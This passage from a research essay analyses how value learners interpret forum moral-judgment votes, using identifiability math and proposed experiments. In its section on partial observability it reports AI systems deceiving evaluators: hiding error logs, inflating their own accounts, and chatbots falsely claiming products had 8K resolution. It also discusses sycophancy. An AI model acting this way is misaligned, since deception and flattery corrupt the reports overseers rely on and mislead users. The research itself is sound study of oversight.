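If both groups cleared the person whose post they had read, that alone wouldn't show whether they were judging the story as told or the events behind it, because the two posts would state different facts. But the researchers could then show everyone the post they hadn't read and ask whether their first vote had been a mistake. A yes would suggest that the judge had been trying to work out what happened.

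## What a value learner acquires under each reading

A dataset of forum votes doesn't show which judges would take back their vote after hearing the other side, so anyone who trains a value learner on it has to make an assumption about whether the judges voted on the story as told or on the events behind it. Two learners built on different assumptions can fit the same votes equally well and still give different verdicts on a case from outside the forum.

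### The four targets

Let *v*(*x*) be the share of judges who vote YTA on a text *x*, and count every other vote as NTA. Earlier, *J* turned a course of events into one judge's vote. Here it gives the share of people who would blame the narrator for those events, and *C* gives the share who would condemn a given kind of person. *B*(*e* | *x*) is the probability that judges assign to the events *e* after reading *x*.

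| Reading | What the vote share equals | What the learner should recover |
|---|---|---|
| Face-value | *v*(*x*) = *J*(*x*) | Blame for the story in these words |
| Discounting | *v*(*x*) = *J*(facts stated in *x*) | Blame for the stated facts |
| Reconstruction | *v*(*x*) = Σₑ *B*(*e* \| *x*) *J*(*e*) | Blame for a course of events |
| Character | *v*(*x*) = *C*(impression of *n*, given *x*) | Disapproval of people who come across like this |

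BayesBench assumes that a verdict doesn't depend on style, which fits the discounting row. The sum in the reconstruction row is the probability of each version of the evening times the share of people who would blame the narrator for it, added up over all versions. This assumes that each judge settles on one version and votes on that. If judges instead weigh the versions and vote for the likelier verdict, the formula would be more complicated, but it would still combine a belief about the events with a moral standard. A learner meant to recover only the standard has to separate it from the belief.

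### When half the judges vote YTA

Suppose the birthday dinner post gets 50% YTA. A face-value learner concludes that half of people think a guest should stay after being humiliated, while a discounting learner concludes that roughly half think a guest should stay after a harsh remark.

A reconstruction learner can explain the split without any disagreement about manners. Suppose the judges see a 50% chance that the narrator left out an aggravating fact, such as arriving two hours late. They vote YTA 90% of the time if they think there was such a fact and 10% of the time if they think there wasn't:

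0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

On this account, most people would excuse a punctual guest for leaving and most would blame a late one, but they disagree about what happened.

A character learner picks up how people react to the narrator's tone. It learns that half of people dislike someone who writes "I didn't make a scene, I just left", and it would apply this equally to a post about rent and a post about a birthday.

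In a case with complete records, another guest has filmed the whole evening. The film shows that the narrator arrived at seven, nobody had quarrelled, and nothing prompted the sister's remark. The face-value learner predicts that 50% of people will blame the narrator. The discounting learner predicts the same, because the film confirms the stated facts. The reconstruction learner predicts 10%. The character learner has to go by how the narrator comes across on film, so its prediction could be anything.

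The face-value learner's 50% also depends on an assumption about how the film is described. The film doesn't contain the word "humiliated", so someone has to put it into words before this learner can use it. If they use the narrator's words, the learner has seen that story before, but if they use neutral words, it has to guess how much the wording mattered.

If the film instead shows the narrator arriving at nine, the reconstruction learner predicts 90% blame. The face-value learner has no estimate of how much lateness adds to the blame, because lateness wasn't in the story it learned from.

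### One equation and three unknowns

Let *q* be the chance that judges give to the aggravating fact, *J*₁ the share who would blame the narrator if it were true, and *J*₀ the share who would do so if it weren't. Then

*v* = *q* *J*₁ + (1 − *q*) *J*₀

The forum supplies only *v*. Many combinations of the other three quantities produce the same 50%:

| Suspicion *q* | Blame with the fact, *J*₁ | Blame without it, *J*₀ |
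|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any value | 50% |
| 25% | 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 60% | 10% |

When *q* is zero, the reconstruction learner makes the same prediction for the filmed evening as the face-value and discounting learners. If we assume only that an aggravating fact never reduces blame, *J*₀ can't be higher than *v*. The share of people who would blame a punctual guest could then be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

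More votes on the same post measure *v* more precisely but don't add an equation. More posts of the same kind don't help either. Suppose the forum has 1,000 posts whose narrators might all be hiding the same kind of fact, and that *J*₁ and *J*₀ are the same for all of them. Each post adds one equation, but it also adds its own *q*, because some narrators sound more suspicious than others. That makes 1,000 equations with 1,002 unknowns. If the posts describe different conduct, each one adds three unknowns.

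*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this limit in general. The proof uses two worlds that produce the same forum archive. In one, people really are divided about guests who leave. In the other, nearly everyone would excuse a punctual guest, but half suspect this one of hiding something. A system has to tell a punctual guest either "people are divided" or "nearly everyone would back you". Because the archive is the same, the system gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A larger archive of the same kind does not change this. The proof does not rule out other remedies, such as reliable statements of what people prefer, interventions, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds.

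Economists who infer preferences from choices have the same difficulty. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers can't infer both what people want and what they believe from choices alone. Sometimes they can assume one and infer the other. In one study, researchers could reasonably assume that professional tennis players wanted to win the game, so they were able to infer what the players believed about serving in different directions. Neither can be assumed for forum judges, because their moral standards and their suspicions are both unknown in advance.

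Another common assumption is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. On the forum, judges would then suspect a hidden fact exactly as often as there is one. That is doubtful, since mock jurors who heard only one side corrected too little for the missing one.

An example shows what the mistake would cost. Suppose that half the narrators of one kind of post are hiding their lateness, and a quarter of the narrators of another kind. Judges suspect it only half as often as they should, so *q* is 25% for the first kind and 12.5% for the second. With *J*₁ at 90% and *J*₀ at 10%, the vote shares are 30% and 20%. A learner that assumes accurate beliefs solves

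0.5 *J*₁ + 0.5 *J*₀ = 0.3

0.25 *J*₁ + 0.75 *J*₀ = 0.2

and gets *J*₀ = 10% and *J*₁ = 50%. It is right about the punctual guest, but it concludes that people are evenly split over one who arrived two hours late and then walked out, when 90% would blame that guest. Its error doesn't show up in the votes, which it fits perfectly. Rawat and Rust give a similar warning about rewards: if a researcher wrongly assumes the value of some action, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about new circumstances.

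An even split can also come from inattention. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people choosing the better of two options and models the log-odds of their choice as

*η* + *β*Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that a person would see after careful thought, *β* is how much attention they pay, and *η* is a default tendency, such as a habit of siding with narrators. A learner can infer only the total from the choices. A 50–50 result might mean the options are about equally good, or that one is much better and people missed it. If a narrator buries the two hours in a long paragraph, a split vote could mean people are divided about lateness or that many skimmed.

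Xing also shows that inattention raises the minimum number of labels needed to tell which option is better, even when the researcher knows how large the inattention is. That number grows roughly as 1/*β*², so halving attention roughly quadruples it.

Measuring something besides the vote can help. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to pick which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but response time gave some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Reading times might identify forum judges who skimmed, but they would be harder to interpret, because someone who spends a long time on the dinner post may be imagining the sister's side or may just read slowly.

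### Learning from people who see only part of what happened

Companies train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Standard theory assumes that these evaluators see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when they don't.

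In their model, an evaluator sees some observations *o*, such as a log file, and forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*) about the sequence of events *s* that produced them. If *G*(*s*) is the true value of those events to the evaluator, then the observations are worth

Σₛ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*)

and the evaluator tends to prefer whichever observations score higher. This has the same form as the reconstruction row in the table of targets, with observations in place of the post.

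A naive learner treats the evaluator's preferences as judgments of what actually happened. Even with unlimited data, it learns only how good things look to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues show that training a system on what it learns can go wrong in two ways.

In Lang and colleagues' first example, an assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages. If an installation fails and the log doesn't mention it, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a system increases the evaluator's overestimates and scores better as a result.

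In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log the evaluator would rather not read. An evaluator who is too suspicious will assume that no message means the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to produce the long log. This is overjustification, in which a system reduces the evaluator's underestimates but does worse overall. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

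They prove that when the events fully determine what the evaluator sees, behaviour that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The comparison is with behaviour that is best but doesn't look it.

Both could happen at the birthday dinner. A household robot that learned from votes on its own accounts of its conduct might leave out that it arrived late, at nine. If the judges were very suspicious, it might arrive on time but spend the party finding witnesses who could confirm it. The theorem doesn't directly cover this robot, because Lang and colleagues set aside systems that tell the evaluator what they did. But a robot that writes its own account has more ways to mislead than an assistant that can only hide a line in a log.

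### When modelling the evaluator's beliefs helps

Lang and colleagues then ask what a learner could recover if it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The answer depends on whether different values could produce exactly the same feedback. In the dinner example, with *q* at 50%, raising *J*₁ by five percentage points and lowering *J*₀ by five leaves the vote share unchanged, so even a learner that knows *q* can't rule out that change from the votes on that post.

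The ambiguity is the set of changes to the values of event sequences that would leave the evaluator's feedback the same. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the value of every sequence up to a constant, and adding the same amount to every value doesn't affect which behaviour is best. If it contains anything else, even a learner with a correct model of the evaluator can choose dangerous behaviour. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden. The feedback fixes only an average of the values of these two cases, so a learner could place an arbitrarily high value on hiding errors.

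Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of their software examples with a simulated evaluator. The naive method chose the wrong behaviour in all four. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that the ambiguity has vanished. "Small" can still be large in practice if the evaluator's beliefs hardly vary. For two posts with the same *J*₁ and *J*₀,

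*J*₁ − *J*₀ = (*v*₁ − *v*₂) / (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

If judges suspect one narrator with a probability of 50% and the other with 49%, an error of one percentage point in either vote share moves the estimated gap between *J*₁ and *J*₀ by 100 points. A learner therefore needs posts that arouse clearly different amounts of suspicion.

### Later proposals

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the model of the evaluator more realistic. People think about features of an evening, such as whether the guest was late, rather than assigning probabilities to complete histories of it. Lang and Forré therefore have the learner attribute each piece of feedback to the features the evaluator believed were present. They mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved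 when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could still have inferred that they wanted the ball grasped.

They show that the learner can recover the evaluator's values if it can combine the believed features from different observations to match those of any case that could really occur. Suppose that judges see a 50% chance of lateness in the dinner post, which gets 50% YTA, and a 25% chance in a similar post, which gets 30%. Taking the second post twice and subtracting the first leaves one dinner with no lateness, since 2 × 25% − 50% = 0. Doing the same with the votes gives

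2 × 30% − 50% = 10%

which is the blame for a punctual guest. The method fails if no post makes judges think of lateness. In that case, no combination of posts contains it, and the votes reveal nothing about how people judge it.

Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features a real evaluator uses. They prove that a learner doesn't need the exact list if it has a richer model that can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model could. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

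*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers a learner that has to infer hidden facts using an imperfect model of the world. One part of the learner's error bound shrinks as people supply more comparisons. Another part comes from its mistaken beliefs about the hidden facts, and more comparisons don't remove it. In the paper only the learner has inexact beliefs, whereas on the forum the judges have them too, but in both cases fixing the beliefs matters more than collecting another million votes.

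In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) change what evaluators see instead of modelling what they believe. They trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers, given straight after a conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but the customers increasingly bought things that didn't meet their needs. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers instead rated the chatbot after seeing a simulated outcome of their purchase, it learned to admit that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. In a study with human participants, people also did better with chatbots trained this way.

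The forum equivalent would be to show judges the film of the evening before they vote. Simulation works for televisions because the simulator can check a table of true product features, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. It wouldn't be enough for the dinner, because anyone simulating the evening from the narrator's post would leave out the two hours again.

If none of these methods is available, a learner can still be cautious. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing whatever performs best in the worst case among all the values that fit the feedback. For the dinner post, blame for a punctual guest could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. A learner that predicts 25% can be off by at most 25 points, while the face-value learner, which predicts 50%, could be off by 50.

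### Which target suits which use

A label's usefulness depends on the question people answered when they produced it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that annotators label the same objects differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether something breaks a rule. Training a model on factual labels introduced a notable error when the model was used to judge violations. Forum verdicts may have a related problem, because on the reconstruction reading each verdict answers both a factual question and a moral one.

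If the aim is to predict how a community will react to a post, as in Scruples, the right target is the vote share *v*(*x*) itself. But the prediction may stop working if the judges' suspicions change. After a well-publicised hoax, for example, judges might raise *q* for the dinner post from 50% to 70%. The YTA share would then rise from 50% to 66%, even though nobody had changed their mind about how guests should behave.

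A system that advises someone on their own quarrel needs *J*, the standard for events. The person asking knows when they arrived, even if the system doesn't. Telling them that "people are divided" would mislead them either way, since 90% would excuse a punctual guest and 90% would blame a late one. It would be better for the system to give both answers, or to ask first when they arrived.

*What Did They Mean?* (2026) examines how language models interpret ambiguous social situations, and argues that a response can acknowledge uncertainty and still steer the user towards one interpretation or next step. For example, an adviser might write, "I only have your side, but your sister's comment was cruel and you deserve an apology." The first clause is accurate, but the adviser then responds as if the post were the whole story.

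*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The researchers also compared responses from 11 models with human responses. According to Stanford University (2026), the material included 2,000 prompts based on r/AmItheAsshole posts whose narrators the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On these and on general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did.

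YTA posts are probably a safer standard for this purpose than NTA posts. Their narrators lost despite telling the story themselves, and the facts narrators leave out usually count against them, so the full story would tend to confirm the verdict. The exception is a narrator who lost because judges suspected something that never happened. A model that sides with that narrator may be right.

A system that acts on events it can observe also needs *J*, but it shouldn't add the judges' suspicions. Suppose a system moderates a group chat, has the complete log, and sees someone leave after an unprovoked insult. If it has learned forum vote shares, it may assign that person 50% of the blame, even though much of that blame came from suspicions that the log rules out. A target based on character would be worse, because the system might penalise people for writing awkwardly. That target suits narrower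 questions, such as which narrators readers will like.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

Researchers could adapt the before-and-after design of *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, which produced 4,318 pairs of judgments on posts covering 32 topics. Participants would vote, learn something about the conflict instead of how other people voted, and then vote again.

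The most useful addition would be a certificate that the account is accurate and leaves out nothing important. Researchers can issue one truthfully if they invent the dinner and decide in advance what happened. Using the same numbers as before, the readings make different predictions:

| What readers see | Face-value | Discounting | Reconstruction | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 50% YTA | 50% | 50% | 50% |
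| The post with a certificate | 50% | 50% | 10% | About 50% |
| A certified version without the spin | Probably higher | 50% | 10% | Could go either way |

A character judge might think slightly better of a narrator whose honesty has been confirmed, so a small drop after certification wouldn't prove much. A control group should get a certificate about something irrelevant, such as the spelling, in case any official statement makes readers more lenient.

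Another group could learn from the same trusted source that the narrator arrived two hours late. If the reconstruction reading is correct, the researchers would then have three vote shares and could solve for all three unknowns. The certified post gives *J*₀, the post with the revealed fact gives *J*₁, and the original vote share gives

*q* = (*v* − *J*₀) / (*J*₁ − *J*₀) = (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

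The fact has to matter to the verdict. Samanta and colleagues rate parts of a story from 1 to 5 for importance, where 5 means that the detail alone could reverse the verdict, and researchers could use a similar scale to choose the fact. They would also have to check that readers believed the certificate. If a quarter of readers ignored it and suspected the narrator as much as before, the certified post would get 20% YTA instead of 10%, and the researchers would overestimate *J*₀.

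The certificate also helps to test tone, for the same reason that settling the facts helps to test character. Researchers could show a defensive and a plain version of the post, each with and without a certificate. If tone still affects verdicts on the certified posts, that would favour the face-value or character reading. To tell these two apart, they could add self-praise such as "I was very gracious about it". Readers who accept the story as told should become more lenient, while readers who judge character may find the narrator smug.

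Adding the other party's account tests whether readers had already allowed for it. Suppose half of the narrators in a large set of quarrels were late, and the sisters' posts reveal which. Well-calibrated reconstruction judges would start at 50% YTA on average. After reading both sides, they would blame the late narrators 90% of the time and the punctual ones 10% of the time, so the average would stay at 50%. Discounting judges who started at 50% would have no reason to become more lenient towards the punctual narrators. If their blame for the late ones rose to 90%, their average would rise to 70%.

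Reconstruction judges who are not suspicious enough would also move against narrators. If they suspected only a quarter of narrators, their average YTA share would start at 30% and rise to 50%. Researchers could use the certificate to distinguish them from discounting judges, because it would lower the reconstruction judges' share from 30% to 10% but leave the discounting judges' share unchanged. Researchers would therefore need to run both tests on the same posts.

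They could also ask separately how wrong it was to leave, what kind of person the narrator seems to be, and how likely the post is to omit something important. It would be better to ask a different group each question, because a question about omissions can create suspicion, and people who have just voted may choose answers that justify their vote. They could then compare the average answers across many posts. The character reading would be supported if votes followed the ratings of the narrator among posts with similar ratings for the act and for omissions.

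The omission ratings would also provide an estimate of *q* for each post, which the existing datasets lack. A learner could use Lang and Forré's method to combine these estimates with the forum's existing votes. However, the estimates would be too high if people notice possible omissions when a researcher asks about them but not when they vote.
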